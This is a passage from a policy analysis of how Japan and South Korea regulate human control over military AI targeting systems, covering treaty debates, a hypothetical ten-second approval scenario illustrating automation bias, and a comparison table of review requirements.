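Supporters of a treaty have good reason to distrust voluntary principles, which are weakest under attack, when they matter most. If an enemy attacks faster than a government's operators can think, that government will be tempted to give its operators less time, and under the present texts it decides for itself what level of human judgement is appropriate. A treaty could give each side some reason to expect restraint from the other. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, also argued in the campaign's *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* (2026) that armies were already using the technology and that delay put civilians at risk.

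The counterargument is that restraint works only if the enemy joins the treaty and obeys it. Otherwise, South Korea and Japan would be accepting limits that the country they most fear could ignore. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", and North Korea voted against a much milder resolution. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a software setting can determine whether a drone waits for a person's approval before attacking, and an inspector could not tell how it was set by looking at the aircraft.

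Governments that prefer existing law can also point to benefits of military AI. In *REAIM Pathways to Action* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026), the endorsing states argued that military AI, used appropriately, could keep soldiers out of danger, better protect civilians and help commanders make better-informed decisions. Some defences also have to react faster than people can. If dozens of drones approach a radar station at once, nobody can study each one before the station fires. A badly drafted ban could outlaw that defence, whereas existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon.

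But a treaty could allow such defences while restricting where and against what they may fire. For example, it could let an automatic system shoot at missiles and drones but not at people. Existing law also leaves a gap. It requires a commander to do what is "feasible" to verify a target, and less is feasible when the machine is fast. No article of Additional Protocol I sets a minimum time or amount of information for the person who approves an attack.

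Doubts about enforcing a treaty are therefore more convincing than the claim that existing law is enough. But they do not justify Japan and South Korea leaving their own rules vague, because either government could set a standard for its own operators without waiting for Russia.

### A hypothetical example: seconds to decide

Suppose that software scans drone video of a coastline and marks vehicles that look like missile launchers. An operator has ten seconds to approve or reject each one before the next appears, which makes 360 decisions an hour. If the software is right 95% of the time and the operator approves everything, the unit will attack the wrong vehicle 18 times an hour.

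The operator may well approve almost everything, which would in effect leave nearly all the decisions to the software, even though a person formally decides on every attack. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias, and ten seconds is too short to look for another source of information.

In September 2026 Japan's defence ministry presented an analysis of the American war with Iran, in which US forces made decisions faster by using AI to select targets and means of attack. An official warned that working with the Americans would be difficult if the Self-Defense Forces could not keep up, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry wanted to make maximum use of AI while keeping people involved. In the coastline example those aims conflict, because giving the operator more time slows the attack.

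If Japan developed this software itself as part of a weapon system, the project would need both reviews. It would probably pass the policy review, since a person approves each target. The technical reviewers would judge whether the "timing and degree of operator involvement" were appropriate and whether the design included measures against excessive trust. An appendix to the guideline suggests tools for this, including a nine-question test of how much operators trust a system and a way to show how uncertain the software is about each prediction. Reviewers could reasonably demand a longer pause for doubtful targets, but they would not be required to.

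Officials might also disagree about the software's risk class. Its output would clearly affect a destructive function if it sent coordinates directly to a missile launcher. But if it only displayed suggestions on a screen at headquarters, someone could class it as a low-risk information tool, even though the operator would make the same decision in the same ten seconds.

South Korea's AI Basic Act would not apply to software written only for the military. The act makes companies responsible for human supervision of high-impact AI in civilian life, so South Korean law is more explicit about supervising AI in a hospital than about supervising AI that proposes targets. By endorsing the 2023 political declaration, South Korea promised to train operators to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. Such training is of limited use if operators have no time to check the system's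 output.

| Question about the software | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone review it before use? | Yes, under Article 36 if it is part of a weapon; also under the guideline if Japan develops it | Yes, under Article 36 if it is part of a weapon; no published procedure for AI |
| Must a person approve each target? | No explicit rule; "appropriate" human judgement | No explicit rule; voluntary principles on human control |
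| How long must the operator have? | No minimum | No minimum |
| What must limit excessive trust? | Design measures, checked in the technical review | Training, under a voluntary declaration |
| What if the country buys it abroad? | The guideline does not apply | The AI Basic Act's exemption still applies |

The differences would matter in a joint project because Japanese officials would have to review an AI weapon before research began and could cancel Japan's part in it. Japan's guideline would in effect set the rules for South Korean engineers too, unless the South Korean parliament had written its own by then. If the two countries bought the same finished software from an American company instead, neither Japan's guideline nor any South Korean statute on AI would require anyone to check whether ten seconds was enough.
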